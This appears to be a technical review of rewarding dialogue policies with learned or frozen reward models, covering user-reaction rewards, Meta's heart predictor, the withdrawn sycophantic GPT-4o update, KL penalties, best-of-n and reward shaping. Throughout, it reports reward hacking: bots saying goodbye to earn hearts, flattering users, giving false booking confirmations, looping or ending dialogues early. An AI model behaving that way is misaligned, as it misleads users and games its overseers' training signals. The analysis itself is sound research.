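- For similarity, it compared sentence vectors of the user's message and the bot's reply.
- For questions, a reply earned 0.5 for a word such as "where" and 0.5 for a question mark.

Each of these had a weight between 0.12 and 0.16 in the total reward. Jaques and colleagues pointed out that the bot could easily exploit the question reward, since "where?" earns the full point whatever the user answers. A bot can also raise similarity by echoing the user, but the other rewards require the user to do something.

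The log records how users reacted to the bots' replies, but not how they would have reacted to other replies. Q-learning has to estimate the value of those other replies, and its update takes the maximum over a vocabulary of 20,000 words, so it tends to pick words whose value it has overestimated. In live conversations, users' reactions to these words would correct the estimates, but a fixed log provides no such feedback. Jaques and colleagues therefore used the lowest of five estimates of future value and added a KL penalty for departing from the original language model.

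Ninety paid raters chatted with the resulting bots and scored them on five seven-point scales. The plain Q-learning bot scored a total of 11.9 out of 35, and the best bot with the KL penalty scored 14.7. The plain Q-learning bot had learned to ask a question in every turn and to use all 30 tokens allowed in each reply, with lines such as "where did you say to me?"

Each of the other bots trained on a single reward, with the penalty. The bot trained on user sentiment scored 15.4, the one trained on questions scored 14.7, and one trained on users' explicit up and down votes scored 13.0. The margins of error were about 1.5 points either way, so the ranking is uncertain. Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals were a more scalable source of reward, because users seldom voted.

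In a second study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) used a larger log of 46,061 pairs and chose their rewards more carefully. From 30 candidates, they kept the eight that were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. Conversation length did not pass this test. Four of the eight depend only on the bot's text and reward asking questions, sounding cheerful, avoiding repetition within a reply, and avoiding repetition across the conversation.

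This time the comparison included the language model the bots started from. The bots with the KL penalty drew more laughter and positive sentiment than that model, but raters gave them 11.3 and 12.2 points, against 16.0 for the original. Jaques and colleagues suspected that the bots had narrowed their conversation to a few themes that earned high rewards in the log. Among the bots trained on a single reward, the one trained to sound cheerful drew the most positive reactions but got the lowest rating, 12.1. Training on sentiment also no longer led to higher ratings than training on votes, with totals of 14.4 and 14.5.

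The appendix to the 2020 paper reprints the 2019 ratings and adds the starting model's missing score of 18.6. Every bot trained from that model was rated worse. The rewards measured users' actual reactions, but training bots to draw warm reactions made users rate the conversations lower.

### Predicting hearts

Those studies used small bots and small logs. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked with Meta's public assistant, Meta AI. Its users can put a heart on any message, though only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of a new user's messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The correlation may exist because people who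 already like the assistant both give hearts and come back.

The reward model, P[Love], is a classifier built on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. It takes a reply and up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and estimates the probability that the user will give the reply a heart. Han and colleagues trained it on 1 million examples, oversampling replies with hearts to make up 10% of the data and labeling all the others 0.

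On later conversations, P[Love] ranked a randomly chosen reply with a heart above a randomly chosen reply without one 85% of the time. It hardly favored longer replies, but it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal.

Han and colleagues also computed the mean P[Love] score for each of 10 versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. None of these versions had been trained directly to earn hearts. The mean scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rate measured in live tests, so a developer could estimate before a release whether a new version would receive more hearts.

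### Training a policy to earn them

The team then used P[Love] to train the assistant's policy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Three versions differed only in the weight of P[Love]. For the live test, Han and colleagues assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least 1 million prompts.

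| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mean P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts, so an increase of 28% means about 280 more. The confidence interval for the moderate version runs from less than 1% to almost 19%. Even this is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user may send many.

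Han and colleagues report the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages measure changes in the helpfulness model's score, not in users' opinions, and are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. If the scores are in the units of the pairwise loss used to train that model, a drop of 0.25 means a baseline reply would beat an aggressive one in about 56% of comparisons.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The length of replies hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both new versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in consecutive messages, most often when the user's message was unclear. In one example, the high-scoring reply to a user's greeting was that it had been nice chatting.

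### Why the policy learned to say goodbye

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well. For example, a traveller who is happy with a booking may tap the heart on the system's farewell, so the heart is recorded for the farewell instead of the booking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as an average message to have a heart. A policy trained with P[Love] as its reward can therefore earn reward by saying goodbye, even if it hasn't made the booking.

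P[Love] also receives the earlier turns, so it could have learned that a farewell deserves a high score only after the user has finished. But older versions of the assistant seldom said goodbye at the wrong moment, so the log probably contained few examples that would teach the difference.

This also explains why the correlation of 0.95 didn't reveal the problem. It describes how P[Love] ranks the kinds of replies that the 10 existing versions produced, and nothing had pushed those versions toward misplaced farewells. Training on P[Love] favors any change that raises the score, including changes not seen in any earlier version, so a policy can learn to exploit a reward that predicts well across existing models.

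P[Love] continued to predict hearts. Its mean score rose by 18% and 33% in the two new versions, and live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The larger problem was that hearts are an imperfect measure of how well the assistant serves people.

The farewells also account for little of the gain in hearts. Per 100,000 messages, the aggressive version wrote about 2,080 more messages containing "bye" and received about 28 more hearts. If a farewell is twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, the additional farewells account for only about two of those 28. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, which is much harder to classify as an improvement or an exploit.

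Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the underlying difficulty with a simple product:

P(reaction) = P(user likes the reply) × P(user reacts, given the reply)

Suppose 80% of users like a factual answer and 80% like a casual reply. If half of those who like the factual answer copy it, but only 5% of those who like the casual reply do, the copying rates are 40% and 4%. A classifier trained to predict copying would score the factual answer ten times as high, although users like both equally. Similarly, a farewell may get more hearts because it comes when people are inclined to react.

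Wang and colleagues estimate the two factors with separate networks. However, the log records only their product, so many pairs fit it equally well. The proof that their method is unbiased also assumes that its estimates of who liked what are already correct. They tested the method with simulated reactions on three labeled datasets, so we don't know whether it would have prevented the farewells.

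To fix this, Han and colleagues tried several weights and kept the lower one. They considered the moderate version a good balance and saw no repeated goodbyes in it. But its rate of "bye" had still almost tripled, so the lower weight reduced the exploit without removing it.

They also proposed using P[Love] only for replies with a high helpfulness score. In a weighted sum, a high enough P[Love] can make up for a loss of helpfulness. The constraint would prevent this. They expected the helpfulness model to give a farewell a high score only when the user wants to end the conversation, but did not test this.

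### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the update had made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the use of memory, and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback probably made the shift larger, because such feedback can favor agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term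 feedback".

OpenAI's case is weaker evidence about the cause than Meta's experiment, which changed the weight of one reward and kept the others fixed. In OpenAI's case, several things had changed at once, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. A live test that counts thumbs-up measures nearly the same thing as a reward trained on thumbs-up, so it cannot show that the policy has learned to win approval in an unwanted way. Meta's live test had the same limitation, since the version that said goodbye too often also received the most hearts. Meta found the problem by reading the replies and counting how often one word appeared.

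OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the release. It promised to add one and to let behavior problems block a release even when live tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is difficult with a reward model that scores single replies. Han and colleagues warn that signals such as whether a user stays for weeks are much harder to predict from one response.

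*SAGE* (2026) avoids the prediction by comparing whole system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. It chooses prompts for Ash, a mental health chatbot, mainly by how many users return the next day, after excluding any prompt that does worse on tests of safety or sycophancy. These exclusions work like the constraint Han and colleagues proposed, although *SAGE* changes only the prompt, not the model's parameters.

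### Reactions as a secondary signal

Another team at Meta decided against training directly on reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team developed the models behind user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers to predict reactions, including hearts, thumbs-up, and whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes, but found the classifiers too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

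Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. Users also tend to skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a classifier trained on these reactions favors long answers over questions. For example, users would seldom give a thumbs-up to "For how many nights?", even though the booking depends on the answer. Reactions also vary by type of conversation, so a classifier can predict them well by recognizing the type, such as romantic role-play, without judging the reply.

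Nie and colleagues therefore kept only the classifiers for thumbs-up and for continuing, and used their scores as additional criteria when choosing which sampled replies to include in the fine-tuning data. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies.

Training can also make a model ask too many questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training with simulated users who left out necessary information at first. Some tasks required the model to ask for it, and afterwards the model asked needless questions in other conversations. Its developers then penalized the model for unnecessary follow-up questions and for asking when it should have answered. The number of questions in a reply is therefore a poor reward, whether the model is rewarded for asking more or fewer, because a question's value depends on what the user has left out.

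### Learning from the user's next message

A written answer carries more information than a tap, but the simplest way to use it is still to look for certain words, as Jaques and colleagues did with "ha". In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), "thanks" in the user's next message raises the reward and "redo" lowers it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, instead had a model rewrite unsatisfactory replies in line with the user's complaint. They also trained with a reward model that uses the user's earlier conversations.

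Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a separate reward model. They show the language model the user's next message o and measure how this changes the probability of each word yᵢ in the reply that came before it:

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)]

Here x is the conversation so far. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that the answer should have been only yes or no. With the objection in its context, the model gives the extra words a lower probability, so their score is negative and training makes them less likely.

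Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT's models. All four improved on AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of replies, by 0.9 to 8.2 points. The model with the largest gain lost 1.2 points on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts. The training score is intrinsic in the sense used here, but it isn't frozen, because it changes with the policy. It also requires a user's answer, so it can't be computed for a new reply that nobody has answered.

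Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reusable reward model on the same collection. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. They had a language model sort messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. To get more positive examples, they counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of engagement. They then discarded the messages that remained neutral, which left 186,000 examples, and trained the reward model to predict the level.

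Some complaints were unjustified, because users also object when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. With this correction, the 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred a proper refusal in 90.4% of test pairs, compared with 28.5% without it. But the correction also lowered accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful reply was the right choice, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

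Peng and colleagues then used the finished reward model to train a policy. They avoided reinforcement learning, which they considered too resource-intensive and hard to stabilize. Instead, the policy wrote eight replies to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy learned to prefer the best. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when the reward model was trained on ordinary preference data. When the policy learned only from replies it had written before training began, the average was 58.6. All six benchmarks score answers to set tasks, so a habit such as ending conversations early would hardly affect the results.

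## Training and steering a policy with a frozen reward

Developers use a frozen reward model in the same ways whether it comes from a discriminator, a language model's logits, ranked texts or users' heart reactions. They can train a policy to produce higher-scoring replies, or leave the policy's parameters unchanged and use the scores to choose among its replies.

### One training step

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyze the usual training objective:

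J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the frozen reward and π₀ is the reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The coefficient β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify departing from π₀.

A step begins when the policy samples a reply y to a dialogue history x. Suppose it writes "For how many nights?" and the reward model scores this 1.5. The training program then subtracts the KL penalty, which for a single reply is

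β [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

If the policy gives this reply a probability of 0.08 and the reference model gives it 0.02, the bracket is log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.2, the penalty is 0.28 and the net reward is 1.22. Over many sampled replies, the average of the bracket approaches the KL divergence.

Finally, the learning algorithm compares the net reward with the reward it expected for this history, say 0.90. The difference, 0.32, is the advantage A. It is positive, so the update makes the reply more likely. PPO does this by maximizing

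min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where ρ is the reply's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and clip keeps ρ within ε of 1. If we treat the reply as one action and set ε to 0.2, PPO has no reason to raise the probability beyond 0.096 in this step. The clipping restrains a single update, while the KL penalty restrains the total distance that many updates can cover.

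### What freezing gains and loses

The reward model stays fixed throughout training, so the same reply always gets the same score. If the average reward on the same prompts rises, the policy must have changed. Stored dialogues keep their rewards, which is why Li, Lee and colleagues could use a DQN. Developers can switch to another algorithm or train another policy without learning a new reward. They can also inspect the reward model before training the policy, for example by checking whether it scores a false booking confirmation below a true one.

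Training never corrects a frozen reward. If the policy finds a reply that the reward model overrates, the frozen model keeps rewarding it, whereas a co-trained discriminator will soon be trained on that reply as a negative example and lower its score. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives this as a reason for the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. Because r is fixed, we can calculate how much protection the penalty gives.

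### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it may not add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), gives

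π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimal policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof, and *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the same formula by setting a derivative to zero.

The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to control theory, and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Zeng and colleagues used the same formula in reverse, to infer a reward from what people write.

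Suppose the traveller has just asked for a cheap hotel, and the policy has three possible replies. The last three columns show the optimal policy for three values of β.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One moment, please." | 0.60 | 0 | 44% | 19% | 0.3% |
| "The Alder is cheap. Shall I book it?" | 0.39 | 1 | 47% | 34% | 1.3% |
| "Booked. Your reference is 4471." | 0.01 | 5 | 9% | 47% | 98.4% |

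At β = 1, the three products π₀ exp(r) are 0.60, 1.06 and 1.48. They add up to 3.14, so the last reply has a probability of 47%. Halving β squares the factor exp(r/β), which gives the last reply almost all of the probability.

But the system hasn't booked anything. A reward model could make this mistake if it had learned from successful dialogues that booking confirmations are good. If the false confirmation is worth 0, the average true reward is 0.39 under the reference model, 0.47 at β = 2, 0.34 at β = 1 and 0.01 at β = 0.5, while the average learned reward rises from 0.44 to 4.93. When the penalty is this weak, the policy almost always gives the false confirmation.

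The penalty gives little protection because it grows only with the logarithm of a reply's rarity. The false confirmation starts out 60 times rarer than "One moment, please", but a reward that is higher by β log 60, or about 4.1β, makes the two equally likely.

With no penalty, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring reply. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and note that it would happen even with a perfect reward, so the penalty also preserves variety. They interpret π₀ as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as evidence, which makes π* a Bayesian posterior. On this view, a policy can be bad either because π* is a bad target or because training didn't get close to π*. The false confirmation comes from a bad target, so a better optimizer would only produce it more reliably.

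The formula applies directly to a single reply. In a longer dialogue, the policy can change the probabilities of its own replies but not the user's, so r(y) has to include the expected value of the conversation after y.

### Choosing replies without training

Developers can also approach π* without changing the policy's parameters. In reranking, the system generates several candidate replies, scores them with the frozen reward and sends the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n sampling is reranking with n independent samples from the policy. Sun and van der Schaar note that it takes a lot of compute, because the system generates n replies for every one it sends, but that it is a reliable way to evaluate a reward model.

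Best-of-n has no KL penalty, but n limits how far the chosen replies can depart from the reference model. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound grows slowly, from 0.64 for n = 4 to 3.17 for n = 64.

In the hotel example, best-of-n sends the false confirmation whenever it appears among the samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 4% for n = 4 and 47% for n = 64. The optimal policy at β = 1 also sends it 47% of the time. However, best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. If the false confirmation had a reward of 1.1 instead of 5, the optimal policy at β = 1 would send it only about 2% of the time, but best-of-64 would still send it 47% of the time.

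More samples therefore don't always help. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n exploits an imperfect reward when n is large, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on school mathematics problems rises with n and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) explains a gentler variant, soft best-of-n, which lets the designer choose a point between ordinary sampling and always taking the top reply.

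Reward-guided decoding applies the reward while the system is generating text. In GenARM, a method that *PARM* (2025) reviews, the reward model is itself a language model, and the reward for each word is the log-probability it assigns to that word. The system multiplies the reference model's probability for each next word by the reward model's probability raised to the power 1/β. Suppose the reference model gives "cheap" and "lovely" equal probability after "The Alder is", and the reward model gives them 0.4 and 0.1. At β = 1, "cheap" becomes four times as likely as "lovely".

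To guide text generation, a reward model has to score unfinished text. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) shows that scoring partial replies with existing reward models leads to poor continuations, and trains a reward model to pick the best next word directly.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, avoid the problem by scoring only complete replies. Their method, Energy-Based Decoding, samples four replies from a frozen language model and starts from the one with the highest reward. It then cuts this reply at a random point, keeps the beginning and lets the language model write a new ending. It accepts the new version with probability

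min(1, exp([S(y′) − S(y)]/β))

where S is the reward in standard deviations from the mean of the four initial replies. With their setting, equivalent to a β of about 0.29, the method always accepts an improvement. It accepts a reply that is 0.2 standard deviations worse half the time, and one that is a full standard deviation worse 3% of the time. The language model's own probabilities cancel out of this rule because the model also wrote the new ending. Repeated indefinitely, the procedure would sample from π* exactly, but Wang, Chen and colleagues stop after 12 rounds.

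They tested five language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a reward model of 0.6 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 8.8 to 44.5 and Llama-3-8B from 1.5 to 3.9. All five models also improved on MT-Bench, by 0.7 to 1.6 points out of ten. An 8-billion-parameter reward model did no better overall.

The low starting scores explain some of the improvement. None of these models had learned to follow instructions, and they often continued the prompt as if it were ordinary text, so the reward could help a great deal by selecting replies that answered the request. Automated judges graded the open-ended replies, and they may favor the same kinds of replies as the reward model. The method was also slow, taking Qwen3-8B-Base 415 seconds per open-ended question, compared with 21 for ordinary decoding. The main comparison doesn't include best-of-n with the same amount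 of computation, so we can't tell how much repeated rewriting improves on simple reranking.

### One classifier as reward and reranker

In *Towards Robust Online Dialogue Response Generation* (2022), Cui, Meng and colleagues used one frozen classifier both to train a chatbot and to rerank its replies. The chatbot was BART, a small language model they had trained on 18,430 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, in which two people chat about a topic. The classifier had learned from human-labeled examples to recognize replies that contradict earlier turns, and it scored 94% on held-out examples.

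The classifier labeled 93.3% of the chatbot's tenth-turn replies as coherent when people had written the preceding turns, compared with 21.9% when the chatbot talked to itself. The mismatch between human-written and self-written contexts clearly mattered for this small model.

Cui and colleagues trained the policy with PPO, using the classifier's score for "coherent" minus 0.2 times a KL term as the reward. For reranking, they generated candidate replies with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial replies at each step, and sent the candidate the classifier scored highest.

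Reranking and reinforcement learning both raised the coherence rate. Reranking 20 candidates brought it to 86.4% at the tenth turn. Cui and colleagues show the improvement from reinforcement learning only as a curve, without stating its size. Reranking takes more computation, since it needs 20 candidates and 20 classifier scores at every turn, while the trained chatbot writes a single reply.

The 86.4% is also weak evidence of better conversation because the same classifier chose the replies and graded them. It mainly shows that 20 candidates usually include one that the classifier accepts. The classifier's judgments correlated with people's at 0.78 when the chatbot talked to itself, but the classifier had not selected those replies. A reply such as "I don't know" can also pass a contradiction classifier while adding nothing to the conversation. People did not rate the reranked or reinforcement-trained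 versions. They rated only a different method, which trained the chatbot on histories containing some of its own replies and raised coherence ratings in live conversations from 0.63 to 1.32 out of 2.

### Adding a learned reward to a task reward

When a task already has a reward, designers usually add the learned one with a weight:

r = α₁ r_ex + α₂ r_in

Here r_ex is the extrinsic reward and r_in is the intrinsic reward. Li, Lee and colleagues combined log D with their handcrafted reward in this way. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) obtained r_in by prompting a frozen language model, which they call the critic. The prompt contains a task description, a few examples and an instruction to mark the good and bad passages in the policy's text. Each token in a good passage gets +1, and each token in a bad passage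 gets −1.

Suppose a film review praises "breathtaking visuals" but complains that the "story falls flat", and a sentiment classifier scores the whole sentence −2. Counting each word as one token, the critic gives +1 to each of the two words of praise and −1 to each of the three words of complaint. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.2, the praise adds 0.4 to the reward, the complaint subtracts 0.6, and the last word also receives the −2. The word-level rewards let the policy learn which words helped or hurt.

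Cao and colleagues tested this on three writing tasks, none of them dialogue. In the table, the policy is GPT-2 Large, the critic is GPT-3.5, and the baseline is PPO with the extrinsic reward alone.

| Task and measure | α₂ | PPO | PPO with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations of negative prompts | 0.2 | 54.1% | 59.1% |
| Prompts with a toxic continuation in 25 tries | 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.8% |
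| Preference score of summaries | 0.1 | 3.25 | 3.88 |

With Llama 2 as both policy and critic, the toxicity rate fell from 12.5% to 3.7%, so the critic doesn't have to be a stronger model. This version also beat ordinary PPO when both used the same total computation, including the critic's. Five raters judged summaries of 200 posts and scored the new method higher for coverage, factuality and coherence.

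A control experiment supports the idea that the critic helps by assigning credit. Cao and colleagues gave +1 and −1 to randomly chosen tokens, about as many as the critic would have marked, and the benefit disappeared. They also acknowledge that judging the policy will become harder for a frozen critic as the policy improves.

### When the added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

The policy that earns the most from a mixed reward may not be the best one for the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this:

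F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how close the dialogue is to a booking. They proved that r + F has exactly the same optimal policies as r, even if Φ is a bad estimate, although learning may then be slower. Any added reward of a different form changes the best policy in some environment.

The proof uses the same cancellation as the h terms in GDPL. Over a dialogue of N steps, the discounted sum of F is

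γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The policy can't affect Φ(s₀), because the dialogue starts at s₀. If Φ(s_N) is zero, the added reward has the same total for every dialogue with the same start, so it can't favor one over another.

The theorem requires that the shaping term use the same discount factor as the return and that Φ depend only on the state, which for a language model can include the whole text so far. In dialogues that end, the final state must also have a potential of zero. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) explain in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that the policy otherwise has a reason to end in a state with a high potential.

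Sources disagree about whether Φ must also stay fixed. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a frozen potential for language models because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover one that changes with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a later theorem that allows the potential to change over time. The theorem requires each potential to be tied to a particular time, so that the value added on entering a state is also the value subtracted on leaving it. A frozen potential always meets this requirement.

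*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, uses a bicycle example to show what goes wrong without a potential. The numbers also work for a booking. Suppose each turn loses 1 point, a booking earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points whenever the traveller confirms a detail. The system can get the number of nights confirmed for a net gain of 2 points, ask the traveller to reconsider for −1, and then get it confirmed again. Each cycle earns 1 point, so without discounting, enough cycles are worth more than the booking. If the 3 points are instead a rise in potential, reopening the question removes them and each cycle loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

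This has happened in simulated robot control. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment that rewarded a bicycle-riding program for moving towards a goal but didn't punish it for moving away, and the program rode in circles around its starting point.

The other way to exploit such a reward is to end the dialogue early. If three confirmed details give a potential of 9 and the designer forgets to reset the potential to zero when the dialogue ends, a system that hangs up before booking keeps the 9 points.

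Most learned rewards do not have the potential form. Cao and colleagues' critic rewards every token in a good passage, so longer good passages receive more total reward, while log D adds a penalty at every turn. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about bonuses that a language model writes as code, and warns that giving bonuses at every step can favor longer episodes.

Forbes and colleagues propose a way to convert such rewards. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the basic version, in which the policy receives the intrinsic reward as usual, but the last step subtracts the accumulated total. The method works if the reward at each step doesn't depend on later actions. In small grid worlds, it prevented the policy from settling on a bad solution. The tests did not involve language.

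The guarantee also limits what a learned reward can contribute. A potential-based reward can speed up learning, but it can't add a preference that the task reward lacks. If the task reward doesn't depend on politeness, for example, adding a potential-based reward for politeness leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

### A curiosity reward for personalized dialogue

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* applies the theorem to conversation. A teacher policy explains a topic to a simulated student with a hidden preference for either hands-on activities or being told about the topic. An ordinary reward model, which isn't given this preference, scores the whole conversation at the end. A frozen 7-billion-parameter language model reads the conversation after every turn and estimates the probability p that the student has each preference.

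The intrinsic reward for a turn is the increase in the probability of the student's true preference, u*:

r_in = pₜ₊₁(u*) − pₜ(u*)

Another version uses the increase in log p(u*) and, like the first, is a difference of a potential. A third version is not, because it gives a reward of p(u*) − 0.5 at every turn. With the weight of 9, once the classifier has identified the student with certainty, the teacher receives 4.5 points for each further turn under the third version. Under the first, it receives about 4.5 points in total, however long the conversation lasts. The third version did make conversations longer in training.

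Gemini 1.5 Pro compared conversations from each version with those of a policy trained on the final score alone. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version won.

| Intrinsic reward at each turn | Personalization | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in p(u*) | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Increase in log p(u*) | 74% | 57.5% |
| p(u*) − 0.5 | 63% | 40.5% |

All three rewards made the teacher adapt better to the student, but only the logarithmic version also improved the conversations. When the reward was the increase in p(u*), the teacher learned to ask about the student's preference in its first turn. These results come from simulated students and an automated judge.

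Under the theorem, the best policy stays the same, so any gain would have to come from faster learning. But the increases add up to the final probability minus the initial one, and the published formula has no last step that returns the potential to zero. The teacher therefore keeps up to 4.5 points for ending with a well-identified student, which can change the best policy. That may have helped here, because the end-of-conversation score did not depend on what the student wanted.

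The experimenters also tried rewarding the teacher for the classifier's certainty, whichever preference it predicted. Teachers trained this way tried to make the student look like one particular type. In one conversation, the teacher insisted on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. The accuracy-based rewards avoid this problem because they compare the classifier's estimate with the true preference. The experimenters could make that comparison only because they had assigned the preference themselves, and a recorded conversation with a real user seldom has such a label.

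## Rewards that make dialogues loop or end too soon

A learned reward can ruin a policy if it has the same sign at every turn. When every turn earns points, the policy can raise its total reward by keeping the traveller talking, and when every turn loses points, it can limit the loss by ending the dialogue early. Both faults come from adding up the rewards across turns, so they can occur even if the reward model scores each reply correctly.

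Researchers commonly turn a discriminator's output D into a reward using either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. At D = 0.59, the first gives about 0.9 per turn. At D = 0.74, the average that Li, Lee and colleagues measured on human dialogues, the second gives about −0.30. The table shows the returns with a discount factor of 0.99 when every turn gets the same score.

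| Dialogue | +0.9 per turn | −0.30 per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging up after 2 turns | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Booking after 12 turns | 10.2 | −3.4 |
| Looping for 40 turns | 29.8 | −10.0 |

With the positive reward, the loop earns nearly three times as much as the booking. With the negative one, hanging up is best.

A large reward for success can outweigh the second effect. Suppose a booking earns 80 points, as it did for Li, Lee and colleagues. On turn 12, those points are worth 71.6 after discounting, and the booking returns 68.2. If the policy always succeeds, a reward of just 3.2 points is enough to make booking better than hanging up. If it succeeds in only 5% of its attempts, as it might early in training, the reward has to be about 63 points before trying to book is better than hanging up.

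The same 80-point bonus is less effective against stalling. With +0.9 per turn, booking on turn 12 returns 81.9, far more than the loop, but stalling until turn 40 and then booking returns 83.9. Postponing the booking by one turn lowers the return only if the bonus exceeds about 89 points.

### When an ending is worth zero

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, analyzed this bias in simulated robot control, not language. They traced it to a default, seldom noticed by programmers, that gives the end of an episode a value of zero because no rewards follow it. Zero is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one.

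Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. By the formula for D*, the best discriminator gives 0 to the step back, 1/2 to the step from 1 to 2, and 2/3 to the final step. Under −log(1 − D), these steps earn 0, 0.69 and 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route returns 1.78 and the loop returns 2.44. The step back correctly earns nothing, but the loop returns more because it earns the reward for the step from 1 to 2 twice.

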